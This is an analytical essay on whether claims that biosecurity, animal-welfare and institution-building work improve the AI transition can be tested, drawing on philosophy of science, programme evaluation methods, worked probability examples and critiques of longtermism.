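# Can claims that non-AI work improves the AI transition be tested?

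## What is claimed for non-AI work, and by whom

Governments pay for pathogen surveillance, the routine search for new outbreaks of disease, so that they can stop epidemics early. In 2025, researchers at Rethink Priorities, an organisation that studies how charitable money can do the most good, gave another reason to fund it. They argued that biosecurity work also produces expertise and arrangements for international cooperation that could prove very valuable in an AI crisis, for example if governments had to coordinate on AI as they do in a pandemic.

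People who work on animal welfare, climate change and better government now claim that their work will improve the AI transition, the period in which AI becomes capable enough to reshape economies, governments and military power. Their work is non-AI work, meaning that its direct aim is something other than AI.

Writers disagree about when that period will come and how long it will last. *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* treats 2030 as a realistic date for "transformative" AI, meaning AI so broadly skilled that its use would drastically alter economic, political and social structures. *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* uses a timeframe of 10 to 15 years. In a July 2026 essay, *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Caleb Watney reported that researchers at AI laboratories see a realistic chance that AI systems will start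 improving themselves in a loop within 12 to 24 months. The Rethink Priorities team expects many separate events, spread over time and across countries, more than it expects a single decisive moment. A long transition would give slow work time to pay off and observers time to see whether it does.

A theory of change states the causal steps by which an activity is meant to produce a result. A malaria charity's theory can be short. Donors buy bed nets, families sleep under them, mosquitoes infect fewer children, and fewer children die. Researchers can check every step. If the charity adds that healthier countries will handle AI better, the theory gets longer, and nobody has observed its last steps because they are in the future.

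### Why charities and funders make the claim

Some people within philanthropy are pressing non-AI projects to account for AI. *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* addresses effective altruists, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. It calls on every cause to build transformative AI into its theory of change, and argues that global health and animal welfare projects that would not survive such a change are unlikely to be the best use of resources. The Rethink Priorities team heard similar doubts from people outside AI at a conference, who questioned the worth of their own projects, and from potential funders, who were sceptical of non-AI causes. Based on what it calls anecdotal evidence, the team says a project now needs either to achieve a lot within a couple of years or to have a plan that fits an AI future.

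Animal campaigners had to explain their plans even before AI was a consideration. *The Tsunami is Coming*, by an animal campaigner with ten years' experience, describes how the group Direct Action Everywhere unveiled a forty-year roadmap to animal liberation in 2015. Over the next decade, even campaigners for cage-free eggs came under greater pressure to say how and when their work would lead to larger change. Campaigners with a plan that runs to 2055 must now also say what happens if AI transforms the economy in as little as five years.

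Charities in education, labour and the arts have a clear financial incentive to describe their work in AI terms. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, the foundation will invest at least $1 billion over a year in several programmes, including "AI resilience". Humanity AI (2026) opened a $10 million call in September for community-led projects that shape how people build, govern and use AI. The call covers all three fields and invites applicants who have not typically thought of themselves as having a role in shaping AI.

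The claims may still be true, but a charity under such pressure has reason to make them with or without evidence, so a funder learns little from how many charities make them.

### Capacity

Watney, head of public policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, is setting up a team there to build what he calls "wise, capable institutions" for the transition, inside and outside government. Capable institutions accomplish the goals they set, and that capacity depends on legal authority, flexible funding, technical talent and the ability to carry a decision through. In his example, a capable institution would not accidentally open a months-long loophole in the enforcement of semiconductor export controls. Wise institutions exercise good judgment under uncertainty, know the limits of their knowledge, and act decisively when needed. Watney admits that this may sound "a bit mushy". Claims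 about capability are easier to test than claims about wisdom, because it is much easier to count an agency's engineers than its good judgments.

Watney emphasises capacity because he doubts that any one treaty, law or technical breakthrough will settle how AI goes. He expects institutions to have to make many decisions as the facts change. He takes his title from the mathematician John von Neumann, who recommended much the same approach to nuclear weapons and climate engineering in 1955. Watney also expects policy to move in bursts. Within a year of the Sputnik launch, the United States had created NASA, the research agency DARPA and a national programme of education funding, and Congress wrote most of the country's modern biosecurity rules shortly after the anthrax attacks. If a similar shock comes in AI, legislators will use whatever proposals and people are available. Watney therefore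 argues for training staff and drafting laws beforehand, with enough support in both parties that the next administration does not dismantle the new institutions.

Much of what Watney wants is direct AI work. His list includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that assesses AI models, as well as independent auditors of AI companies and an AI accident investigator modeled on the one for transport. He also wants Congress to have more capacity to deal with AI, though a better-staffed Congress would serve every field. Watney also oversees Coefficient Giving's Abundance and Growth Fund, and the policy agenda behind it covers housing, energy, permits and clinical trials. He calls the whole remit coherent because the building blocks of institutional capacity are the same in every field, so good outcomes are correlated. His essay's claim for non-AI work is that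 efforts to speed up clinical trials or building permits also leave government better able to deal with AI.

### Resilience

Resilience is a society's ability to absorb a shock, recover from it and adapt. The Rethink Priorities argument about biosecurity is about resilience, and the team extended it to other causes, though it called this extension more speculative. Better climate prospects and easier access to resources might make countries more prosperous and cooperative, which could ease tensions between the states that have to manage AI. The team's general advice to anyone who fears an AI catastrophe was to strengthen society on all other fronts, so that it is healthier, wealthier and more united when it faces the upheaval.

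Watney makes a similar argument, using the writer Michael Nielsen's comparison with fire. People made fire safer mainly by writing building codes, developing better materials, installing detectors, selling insurance and professionalising the fire service, rather than by improving matches. On this view, AI safety also includes making the surrounding world harder to damage.

The biosecurity example contains two claims that need different evidence. One is that if AI helps somebody make a biological weapon, defences against outbreaks will face the kind of threat they were designed for. Hayley Clatterbuck, answering readers' comments for the Rethink Priorities team, gave the example of rules that make it harder to buy the ingredients of a biological weapon. These rules may be a good bet today but not a great one, because an attacker's main obstacle is knowledge. If AI removes that obstacle, the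 rules become much more valuable. OpenAI's description of its foundation's biosecurity programme also fits this claim, since it covers both natural and AI-enabled outbreaks.

The other claim is that experts and channels of cooperation from pandemic work would help in an AI emergency that has nothing to do with disease. This claim depends far more on transfer, meaning how far a gain made in one field helps with AI problems. A laboratory network that spots a new virus quickly will also spot an engineered one, if it tests for the right things. It is much less obvious that the officials who run the network could help negotiate limits on AI training.

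The Rethink Priorities team claimed that non-AI work would contribute to a good AI transition, but not that it was the most effective way to achieve one. The team acknowledged that someone still had to establish the causal mechanisms.

### Norms

In *Aligning AI to Animal Welfare*, which announced a new team for this work in 2026, the animal advocacy group Anima International claims that the values in today's AI systems could have an outsized influence on the future and affect trillions of animals. The group worries that AI will make factory farming cheaper and more widespread, and that later systems will inherit earlier systems' attitudes to animals.

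Advocates see two routes to a better result. The older is to persuade the public to care more about animals, so that AI trained on what people write, or built to serve what they want, will give animals more weight too. A commenter on *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World*, who works on animal welfare, thought many advocates were hoping for this and that it was too slow. The other route is to influence AI developers. Anima International wants to supply accurate, well-sourced training material about animals, partly through Wikipedia, and to promote benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI models) that measure how a model treats animal interests. It also works on regulation, and reports that it led a successful push to include animal welfare in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It hopes to influence the documents in which companies set out how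 their models should behave as well. In its document, Anthropic directs its model to consider animal welfare. In OpenAI's, by Anima International's reading, animal welfare appears only in an example of a reply that is too moralistic in tone.

Work on the developers' route aims directly at AI, so it counts as AI work even when an animal charity does it. The claims for non-AI work are the one about the public and the idea that decades of animal advocacy have produced the knowledge and campaigning skill that the developers' route needs.

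The benefit of steering AI's values depends on who ends up making decisions, and Anima International considers three cases. If AI remains a tool that people adapt to their own values, steering its values may not matter. If people make decisions with the help of a few companies' models, those models' values have a moderate effect. If AI systems completely replace people in economic decisions, the systems' values determine the outcome. The size of the claimed benefit therefore depends on a forecast about AI, which an animal charity has no special advantage in making.

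### The steps in order

Each proponent's claim contains a series of steps, though none of the proponents numbers them. The norms column gives the steps by which non-AI work is supposed to improve the AI transition through its effect on the public.

| Step | Capacity | Resilience | Norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The work | Funders pay for policy staff, reforms and ready-made proposals | Biosecurity projects train experts and connect governments | Campaigners argue for better treatment of animals |
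| The gain | Agencies and legislatures have more authority, money and skill | Countries detect outbreaks sooner and know whom to call abroad | The public cares more about animals and writes about them differently |
| It lasts | The gain outlives changes of government | Staff and channels are still in place after the grants end | The change in attitudes holds while developers train new models |
| It carries over | Officials use the same skills and powers on an AI decision | Governments use the same people and channels in an AI emergency | Models learn the concern for animals and act on it |
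| The result | Officials decide better than they otherwise would have | Society loses less and recovers faster than it otherwise would have | Fewer animals suffer than otherwise would have |

An observer can check the first two rows today. Watney estimates that CAISI would need about $84 million a year to carry out its part of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, so it is easy to check whether the money arrives. Health agencies can time how long a surveillance system takes to detect an outbreak, and pollsters can ask people for their views on animals. The third row requires another check later.

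The fourth row is harder to test, but not impossible. Researchers can already test how a current model responds to questions about animals, but Anima International lists as unsolved the problem of measuring how AI systems would act if they were more powerful. Every cell in the last row contains the word "otherwise", so testing it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the work, which nobody can observe directly even afterwards.

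### Good in itself, good for AI, or better than AI work

Arguments about these claims often conflate three questions: whether the work is good for its own sake, whether it also helps with the AI transition, and whether it helps more than direct AI work would for the same money. In pandemic preparedness, for example, a trial might show that a surveillance network catches outbreaks a week earlier. That would be strong evidence that the network is worth having, but it wouldn't show whether the network helps with the AI transition. Even if it did help, spending the same money on a team that tests AI models might help more.

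The disputes about testing concern whether the work also helps with AI. Several people who commented on the Rethink Priorities argument thought this was the wrong question. The team had set out to rebut the view that AI makes other causes useless. One commenter agreed that much other work looks about as valuable as before, but found this basically irrelevant. In this commenter's view, people move towards AI because it matters so much more, and non-AI projects could keep all their value and still almost always lose the comparison. Another feared that charities would ask whether their present work is useless given AI, answer no, and make small adjustments, when they should ask whether they could do substantially more good elsewhere. A third suggested, as an illustration, that if work against factory farming kept 30 per cent of its expected value in a world transformed by AI, that loss might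 still justify moving a lot of money.

Clatterbuck conceded that the team's question is unimportant to anyone who believes that AI always outweighs other projects but never undercuts them. She doubted that this belief holds in general, because AI can increase the value of existing work by making a problem worse or raising the stakes of acting on it now, as in the case of the weapon ingredients. She therefore rejected a flat discount on all non-AI causes and asked for case-by-case estimates.

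Others have taken firmer positions on where effort should go. *Longtermists should work on AI* argues that, for most people who give great weight to the far future, AI-related work is the best choice if they put impact above everything else. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* also puts AI at the centre but includes a wider range of work. It holds that the other AI-related causes combined are at least as important as technical alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and biological risk.

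The commenters are right that a funder with a fixed budget has to compare projects. But to compare a non-AI project, such as a surveillance network, with a team of AI testers, the funder must estimate how much the project would improve the AI transition, on top of the good it does anyway. Even if the estimate is zero, at present it is mostly a guess.

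## Breaking a claim into parts that can be checked

A funder who wants something better than a guess has to ask what observation would change their estimate. It is hard to think of one for the claim "stronger public institutions will help the AI transition go well". "Health agencies that receive this grant will lend staff to their government's AI office within two years" is a much smaller claim, but anyone can check after two years whether it was wrong.

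### What a claim has to rule out

In 1919 the philosopher Karl Popper was helping the psychologist Alfred Adler with social work among children in Vienna. He told Adler about a case that did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler easily explained it with the theory, though he had never seen the child, and cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper (1957) recalled the episode in *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*. He was troubled that Adler's theory, like Freud's, could explain both a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who dies trying to save the child. Both theories fitted any behaviour, so observing how people behaved could not provide evidence for or against them.

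Einstein's theory of gravitation, which astronomers tested during an eclipse that same year, was different. It implied that the sun bends passing starlight, so stars close to the sun should appear out of place by a small amount that could be calculated beforehand. If photographs of the eclipse had shown no shift, the theory would have been wrong. Popper concluded that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that it rules out some possible observation. He thought some theories were more testable than others, and that a successful prediction should count only if it could easily have failed. He compared people who make vague forecasts to soothsayers, whose predictions can hardly fail.

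Popper thought untestable ideas could still have value, and he believed Freud and Adler had seen some important things correctly. An untestable idea can also become testable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives his example of Copernicus's sun-centred universe, which at first yielded no prediction that could have refuted it. Later astronomers worked out how to test it.

Strict falsification is too demanding a test for most claims about the AI transition, because they concern probabilities. If a charity says that its work lowers the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, neither a catastrophe nor its absence would contradict that claim. A more workable standard is that people could observe something, in time to act on it, that would be clearly more or less likely if the claim were true than if it were false. This standard departs from Popper, who denied that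 evidence could ever make a theory probable, but it keeps his demand that the person making the claim run a real risk of losing the argument.

### Blaming a side assumption

The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that scientists never test a hypothesis alone, because they also need assumptions about their instruments, the surrounding conditions and other theories to get a prediction from it. When the prediction fails, they learn that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point from physics to all knowledge, and argued that a person can keep any belief by changing enough of the others. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine thesis.

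The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates the problem with the orbits of two planets. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and dropped the assumption that the solar system had only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also differed from the prediction, astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun. That proposal failed, and Mercury's orbit had no satisfactory explanation until Einstein supplied one.

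Suppose a funder pays for an international network of pandemic experts, and the network's supporters predict that governments will turn to it in the first serious AI incident. If the incident happens and no government contacts the network, the supporters can say, perhaps correctly, that the incident was too small, that a new minister had sidelined the network, or that its members needed more training.

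According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper accepted an excuse for a failed prediction if it led to new predictions that could also fail, as the proposal of an eighth planet did. He rejected excuses that led to none, and accused Marxists of using such excuses to explain why capitalism had survived. By this rule, the supporters may blame the minister if they also predict that governments that kept the network in favour will use it next time, and then check whether those governments do.

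The philosopher Larry Laudan objected to Quine that being able to keep a belief does not make it reasonable to keep it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this reply incomplete, because Quine would count our standards of reasonableness among the beliefs we can revise. A funder does not have to settle that dispute. Supporters who write down their side assumptions before the test, including how large an incident has to be to count, have fewer assumptions to blame if the test fails. Testing one step at a time also helps. An evaluator who finds that half of the network's members have left has far fewer places to look for the error than one who knows only that the whole chain failed.

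### Plausible, doable and testable

People who evaluate social programmes have had to work with long chains of this kind for decades. Connell and Kubisch (1998), in *Applying a Theory of Change Approach to the Evaluation of Comprehensive Community Initiatives*, discussed neighbourhood programmes that pursue economic, social and political change together. Evaluators could not randomly assign whole communities to such a programme. Connell and Kubisch proposed that they start from a good theory of change, which must meet three conditions. It is plausible if evidence and common sense suggest that the activities would lead to the outcomes. It is doable if the organisers will have the money, people and political support to carry it out. It is testable if it is specific and complete enough for an evaluator to track its progress.

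A theory can meet these conditions at one step and miss them at the next. In Connell and Kubisch's example of school reform, research supports the step from changes inside schools to better results for students, but there is much weaker support for the idea that a neighbourhood task force will bring those changes about. Connell and Kubisch found that planners easily agree on distant goals and opening activities, and have most trouble with the steps in between. When asked what they will be doing in the fifth year, planners often answer, "Ask us in the fourth year, and we'll tell you." The claims for non-AI work are also weak in the middle, somewhere between the trained official and the AI decision.

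Connell and Kubisch want the organisers to name activities and outcomes in advance, and to say how much change is enough. For example, a school reform might promise fewer than 15 students per adult in core lessons. They want this settled early because evaluators and participants are good at "constructing compelling tales" once they know the result. Funders and residents should be convinced that the programme worked if the organisers set out the steps beforehand, carried out the activities as planned and reached the predicted thresholds, and if no obvious outside change explains the results.

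They concede that the most sceptical researchers would probably not be convinced, but argue that these programmes aim at large changes, and the larger the change, the less anyone needs a perfect comparison with what would have happened otherwise. That is reasonable for a health agency that doubles its laboratory staff, but it doesn't apply to the last step of a claim about AI, where the promised change is a small shift in the probability of an event that nobody has seen.

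Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains people to found charities, turned similar ideas into rules. Its *Nailing the basics* (2023) tells charities to split up steps that can fail separately, such as a government introducing a regulation and then enforcing it. They should say who acts at each step, cite the evidence for that step, ideally give it a probability, and measure the steps they are least certain about. In one example, a programme in India offered families cash for immunising their children. Staff could visit the immunisation camps to see whether they were open, and count how many children came and how many returned for booster shots.

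Charity Entrepreneurship also advises planners to start from the goal and work backwards, because people who start from an activity tend to look for a plausible story that connects it to the goal. A biosecurity charity that adds AI to its case for funding is almost bound to start from the activity, because it already has one. Its account may still be right, but a funder has more reason to check each step.

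### Four factors

One way to do that is to write the claim as a product:

**effect = a × s × t × b**

- *a* is the chance that the work creates capacity that would otherwise be missing.
- *s* is the chance that this capacity lasts until the AI transition needs it.
- *t* is the chance that people then use it on an AI problem.
- *b* is the amount by which using it lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

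As an invented example, a charity gives national health agencies money to set up outbreak-response teams. For a typical grant, it puts *a* at 0.3, *s* at 0.5, *t* at 0.2 and *b* at 0.01, or one percentage point. The effect is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.0003, so the grant lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 3 in 10,000. That could still justify a large grant, because if the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, the grant would save 2.4 million lives in expectation.

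Suppose an evaluator finds working teams in 26 of 40 countries that received grants, and in 24 of 40 similar countries that received none. The rates are 65 and 60 per cent, so her best estimate of *a* is 0.05 instead of 0.3, though with so few countries the margin of error would be wide. The estimated effect falls sixfold, to 0.5 in 10,000, without any new evidence about AI.

Evaluators can also check *s* and *t* by going back years later to see which teams still exist and what work they have taken on. Because the factors multiply, the whole effect is zero if any one of them is zero. A critic can therefore refute this version of the claim by using ordinary evidence about staffing and budgets to show that one factor is zero.

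A supporter cannot prove the claim the same way. Even if every test came out perfectly, so that *a*, *s* and *t* all equalled 1, the effect would equal *b*. In the invented case, *b* is one in a hundred, about 33 times the original estimate, but the charity made that number up. Nobody has measured *b* for any non-AI work, and nobody could measure it directly. To detect a fall in the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 9 per cent by the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 13,500 AI transitions with the capacity and as many without it.

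Analysts can at least make *b* easier to examine. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) describe how an AI capability leads to damage. Developers build it, it spreads, somebody uses it harmfully, a first harm follows, and wider consequences come after. Society can make the harmful use harder, block the first harm, or limit the consequences. If criminals use AI to write convincing fake emails, for instance, a company can hide its staff's contact details, train staff to recognise the emails, or plant false documents on its servers. If a charity says which threat it has in mind and where in the chain its work would intervene, others can examine its claim. The company could send its own staff fake emails and count the clicks. Such results bear on *b* for one threat, but they are far from evidence about a catastrophe, and Bernardi and colleagues make no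 claim about the merits of the measures they list.

The value of *b* may also be negative. A government that gets better at carrying out its decisions will also carry out bad ones more effectively. Faster permits for energy projects, which are part of the agenda Watney oversees, could also speed up the construction of data centres, and some people think the speed of AI development is the main danger. Bernardi and colleagues see an advantage of adaptation in that it can help AI capabilities spread and let developers release their models more openly, but someone who fears that spread would see it as a disadvantage. If *b* is below zero, good results for *a*, *s* and *t* mean that the work does more harm.

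### What the formula leaves out

*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) uses a similar product. It calculates the value of a change by multiplying how much good the resulting state of affairs does per unit of time, how long that state lasts, and what share of that duration is due to the change. Persistence in that framework is a length of time. The *s* in the formula above is stricter, because a response team that lasts ten years but closes a year before the emergency contributes nothing to the effect.

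MacAskill and colleagues also warn that the expected value of a product does not usually equal the product of the expected values. This matters when the steps depend on one another. Suppose half of the countries in the invented case have stable civil services. In those countries, a team has a 90 per cent chance of lasting, and a surviving team has a 36 per cent chance of working on an AI problem. In the other half, the chances are 10 and 4 per cent. The averages are still 50 and 20 per cent, and multiplying them gives a 10 per cent chance that a team both lasts and gets used. The true chance is 16.4 per cent, because the countries more likely to keep their teams are also more likely to use them. This raises the estimated effect from 3 to 4.9 in 10,000.

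The error can also go in the opposite direction. Some teams may survive because a cautious minister confined them to work on disease, and those teams would be the least likely to work on AI. Evaluators can avoid both errors by estimating *t* only among the teams that lasted. In the example with the stable civil services, they would get about 33 per cent.

The formula also covers only one path, and most non-AI work has several. Biosecurity work, for example, could help with engineered outbreaks and also provide contacts for other AI emergencies. Each path needs its own four numbers. In the simplest case an analyst can add up the results, as MacAskill and colleagues do for different sources of value, but if two paths protect against the same catastrophe, adding them counts some of the benefit twice. Supporters also need to list the paths before the results come in. Otherwise, if the contacts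 turn out to be useless, they can switch to justifying the work by its effect on engineered outbreaks.

People also care about outcomes other than catastrophe. Animal advocates who hope to change the values of AI systems, for example, would have to replace *b* with something like the number of animals spared.

### How much one observation should count

Evaluators rarely get an answer as clear as the count of response teams. More often they get inconclusive evidence and have to decide how far to change their minds. Befani (2020), in *Diagnostic evaluation and Bayesian Updating*, sets out a method for this that evaluators use in process tracing, the detailed reconstruction of how a past result came about. The method starts with a claim specific enough to falsify. "The programme had benefits" is too vague, because even a disastrous programme will have helped somebody. She recommends claims as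 narrow as "this organisation used this report to write this document, which shaped this section of its strategy", and wants evaluators to test rival explanations as well.

The evaluator then estimates how likely an observation would be if the claim were true, and how likely it would be if the claim were false. Dividing the first number by the second gives the likelihood ratio. The further the ratio is from 1, the more the observation should change the evaluator's mind.

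In the invented case, the charity gave a 20 per cent chance to the claim that the government will use a surviving response team on an AI problem. Its proposed indicator is that the government's AI office will borrow members of the team for an exercise within two years. If the chance of this is 60 per cent when the claim is true and 15 per cent when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 4.

In an illustrative group of 100 such teams, the claim is true of 20, and 12 of those lend staff. It is false of the other 80, and 12 of those also lend staff. So 24 teams lend staff, and the claim is true of half of them. An evaluator who sees a loan should raise her probability that the claim is true from 20 to 50 per cent. Of the 76 teams that lend nobody, the claim is true of 8, so if she sees no loan, she should lower it to about 10.5 per cent. With the other factors unchanged, the estimated effect of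 the grant rises from 3 to 7.5 in 10,000 if the team lends staff and falls to about 1.6 in 10,000 if it doesn't.

Now suppose the charity proposes a different indicator, that its next annual report will describe the teams as part of the country's "AI resilience". Charities under pressure from funders have reason to write this whatever their teams can do, so the chance might be 90 per cent whether the claim is true or false, which makes the ratio 1. The description would appear in 18 of the 20 true cases and 72 of the 80 false ones. Since 18 out of 90 is 20 per cent, the evaluator's estimate would stay at 20 per cent.

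Befani gives estimates for real kinds of evidence, using the example of one organisation that may have influenced another's strategy. The table applies her estimates, and the invented ones, to a starting belief of 20 per cent.

| Observation | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Belief if seen | Belief if not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI office borrows staff (invented) | 60% | 15% | 50% | 10.5% |
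| Annual report mentions AI resilience (invented) | 90% | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| The two organisations' documents broadly agree | 95% | 50% | 32% | 2.4% |
| The documents share long passages of identical text | 50% | 5% | 71% | 11.6% |

Broad agreement proves little, but its absence nearly rules the claim out. Identical text is strong evidence for the claim, and failing to find it weakens the claim less than a lack of broad agreement would. A good test plan looks for both kinds of evidence, but Befani notes that evaluators who favour a claim tend to look for evidence that would confirm it and neglect evidence whose absence would count heavily against it. The loan of staff is a fairly weak indicator, close to the sharing of confidential drafts in her example, which she puts at 70 per cent against 15 and classes as a "straw in the wind".

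All these percentages are judgments, and Befani warns that people who want a claim to be true tend to forget other explanations, and so underestimate the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is false. An AI office might borrow health officials because it is short of staff. If allowing for this raises the 15 per cent to 30, seeing the loan raises belief to only 33 per cent instead of 50. But once the charity has written the number down, others can challenge it with evidence, for example by counting how often AI offices borrow staff from agencies that never received a grant.

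## The argument that no evidence could count against these claims

An evaluator can count how often AI offices borrow staff from health agencies. Some critics would answer that such counts don't test the claim that matters, which is that non-AI work makes the AI transition go better. They would say that no observation could count against that claim.

Most of these critics were attacking longtermism, the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on how their actions affect the far future, or were worried about projects that aim directly at AI risk. Because they were not writing about non-AI work, a funder has to check how much of each argument applies to a pandemic network or an animal charity.

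In 2025, readers of *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless?*, the Rethink Priorities essay that contains the biosecurity argument, made more direct criticisms. One commenter doubted that a project that looked like a great idea before anyone considered AI would generally look much better afterwards, and wanted strong arguments before believing it. Another would be surprised if the list of most important causes came out much the same whether AI arrives soon or not. Both wanted better reasons, but neither went as far as the critics of longtermism or claimed that evidence was impossible to get.

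### Stakes that can be raised at will

Strong longtermists compare projects by multiplying the number of people who may live in the future by how much each project changes the chance that they will. *A Case Against Strong Longtermism* applies this method to estimates from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who defend the view. Their main estimate is 10²⁴ future people, and they estimate that $100 given to the best global health charities saves 0.025 lives. Spending $100 on reducing the risk of extinction would then do as much good if it lowered that risk by 2.5 × 10⁻²⁶. At this rate, it would be worth spending the whole yearly output of the United States to lower the risk by five in a quadrillion.

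Nobody could measure a change that small. If somebody did show that a project's effect was a thousand times smaller than its supporters had thought, the supporters could reply that the future may be a thousand times larger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that it could contain more than 10⁵⁴ lives. Critics call the reasoning irrefutable because its supporters can make up for any bad result by raising their estimate of the future's size, which nobody can check.

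Supporters of non-AI work could do the same. In the invented case of the outbreak-response teams, the evidence from 80 countries reduces the expected number of lives saved by a grant from 2.4 million to 400,000. The charity could get back to 2.4 million by counting 48 billion lives instead of eight billion, arguing that people not yet born matter too. Large stakes also make a claim harder to refute, because evidence about staffing and budgets can usually show only that a factor is very small, not that it is zero, and a very small number multiplied by 10²⁴ may still be enormous.

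Longtermists can reply that they are not free to choose any number they like. A huge future requires humanity to survive for a very long time, and if the risk of extinction is 1 per cent per century, the chance of surviving 1,000 centuries is about 0.004 per cent. So people who say the risk is high, which makes reducing it sound urgent, also have to accept a smaller expected future. In one of the essay's examples, with ten billion people living in each century, lowering this century's risk by one percentage point saves a billion lives in expectation if the risk is 10 per cent per century, but only 200 million if it is 50 per cent. Longtermists can avoid this conclusion by arguing, as the philosopher Toby Ord does, that the danger is concentrated in the next few centuries and will then fall, but they have to defend that further claim.

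In *The scope of longtermism*, the philosopher Thorstad adds that large effects matter little if their probability falls fast enough as their size grows. Suppose the possible long-term effects of an action follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of ten lives saved. The chance of saving more than fifty lives is then less than one in a million, and astronomical benefits are so improbable that they add almost nothing to the expected value. Thorstad does not say that a bell curve is always the right model, but his point gives anyone who appeals to larger effects reason to explain why their probability doesn't fall faster than their size grows.

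A funder can also avoid basing a decision on one number. *A Case Against Strong Longtermism* borrows a distinction between sequence thinking and cluster thinking from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In sequence thinking, a person makes a best guess at each factor, multiplies the guesses and accepts the result. In cluster thinking, a person considers the decision from several angles and limits the weight of each. The essay compares a grant for lawyers to draft a model treaty on settling space with a grant for malaria medicine in Nigeria. Sequence thinking might favour the lawyers, because the number of future people outweighs every doubt about the lawyers' work. Cluster thinking would probably favour the medicine, because the lawyers have little influence and no record of getting treaties adopted. Multiplying *a* × *s* × *t* × *b* is also sequence thinking,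 and a funder who does it should treat the result as one consideration among several.

However, that product doesn't include the number of future people. If a response team and a team of AI testers protect against the same catastrophe, a funder would multiply both teams' effects by the same number of lives, so that number can't change which team ranks higher. The irrefutability objection therefore doesn't settle whether non-AI work helps with AI. It matters much more when someone cites an AI benefit to argue that the work does more good than bed nets. For instance, if there will be only 10¹⁴ future people, bed nets do more good than the measures against asteroids and pandemics that Greaves and MacAskill consider.

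The Rethink Priorities team gave no figures for its biosecurity argument, so it can't be accused of inflating them. A charity that does give figures can answer most of the objection by stating the number of lives before the results come in and keeping to it. That number is another of the side assumptions Duhem and Quine warned about, and it is unusually easy to fix in advance.

### No way to learn from mistakes

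*A Case Against Strong Longtermism* also objects that longtermist projects get no feedback. Many projects fail even when people had good reasons to expect success. Testing lets funders drop the failures, improve the rest and sometimes discover something unexpected, and these gains build on one another. Without testing, projects can improve only in ways people can imagine. The essay concludes that funders should start out strongly sceptical of work whose results nobody can test.

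Scared Straight was a plausible idea that went badly wrong. In the 1970s, prisoners serving life sentences in New Jersey began meeting teenagers who had broken the law or seemed likely to, to frighten them away from crime. The programme is the first example in *Social interventions gone wrong*, a quiz by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in which readers guess which of eight social programmes helped, had no effect or made things worse.

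*'Scared straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency*, a review of programmes of this type published by the research organisation Cochrane, covered nine American studies with 946 teenagers, almost all of them boys. It found that the odds of offending were 68 per cent higher for teenagers who took part than for similar teenagers who did not (an odds ratio of 1.68). If 30 out of 100 teenagers would have offended without the visits, about 42 would have offended after them. The margin of error for the odds ratio runs from 1.10 to 2.58, so the harm may have been much smaller or larger, but the whole range indicates harm. The review concluded that doing nothing would have been better.

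Researchers discovered this only because they followed the teenagers and recorded their offences. Neither the quiz nor the review is about AI. The worry is that some non-AI work may also do harm, and that nobody will record the outcome that would reveal it.

One reply is that most of the steps do give feedback. A team that wants to detect new diseases can hide a known virus in its samples and see whether its method finds it. A charity that trains officials can check where the officials work five years later. A claim that nobody has checked in such ways may still be testable.

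*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) illustrates the difference. Its author, a professional evaluator who was new to AI safety and had no stake in it, examined how programmes that prepare people for careers in the field judge their own impact. These programmes are small, most last less than six months, and the people who run them generally have no training in evaluation and no spare time. The evaluator sympathised, but argued that the programmes could use cheap methods to review past results without slowing down, and that a field that spends this much on training without knowing whether it works "is not moving fast, it is moving blind". The same methods would suit a programme that trains health officials.

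This reply is right about the early steps, but Scared Straight also shows the reply's limits. If evaluators had only asked the teenagers whether the prison frightened them, many would probably have said yes, and the programme would have looked like a success. Its theory failed at the next step, from fear to behaviour, and only the record of offences could show that. Similarly, a charity could show that its response teams exist, that they last and that AI offices call on them, but the teams could still give bad advice.

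*Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* (2026) calls this "hidden failure". It describes a project's impact as adoption multiplied by effectiveness. Adoption, meaning that people use the work, is easy for a project to check. Effectiveness is much harder to see, so a project can have users, citations and funding and still make things worse. The essay is about AI safety, but the distinction applies equally to non-AI work. The factors *a*, *s* and *t* are mostly about adoption, while *b* is about effectiveness.

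Bostrom proposed a partial solution, which is to watch for signposts that suggest whether the risk of extinction is rising or falling, such as the degree of international cooperation. *A Case Against Strong Longtermism* accepts that signposts would allow some testing, but raises two difficulties. First, it is hard to tell whether a particular effort increased cooperation, even long afterwards. The essay's example is the question of whether the Kellogg-Briand Pact, a 1928 treaty in which states renounced war, made war between great powers less likely. Second, even with a perfect measure of cooperation, no test would confirm that more of it means less risk, or how much less.

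Biosecurity work faces both difficulties, since its supporters hope that cooperation on pandemics will help governments cooperate on AI. An evaluator can check whether health officials in two countries talk more often than before, but would still have to assume that this contact makes an AI emergency less dangerous.

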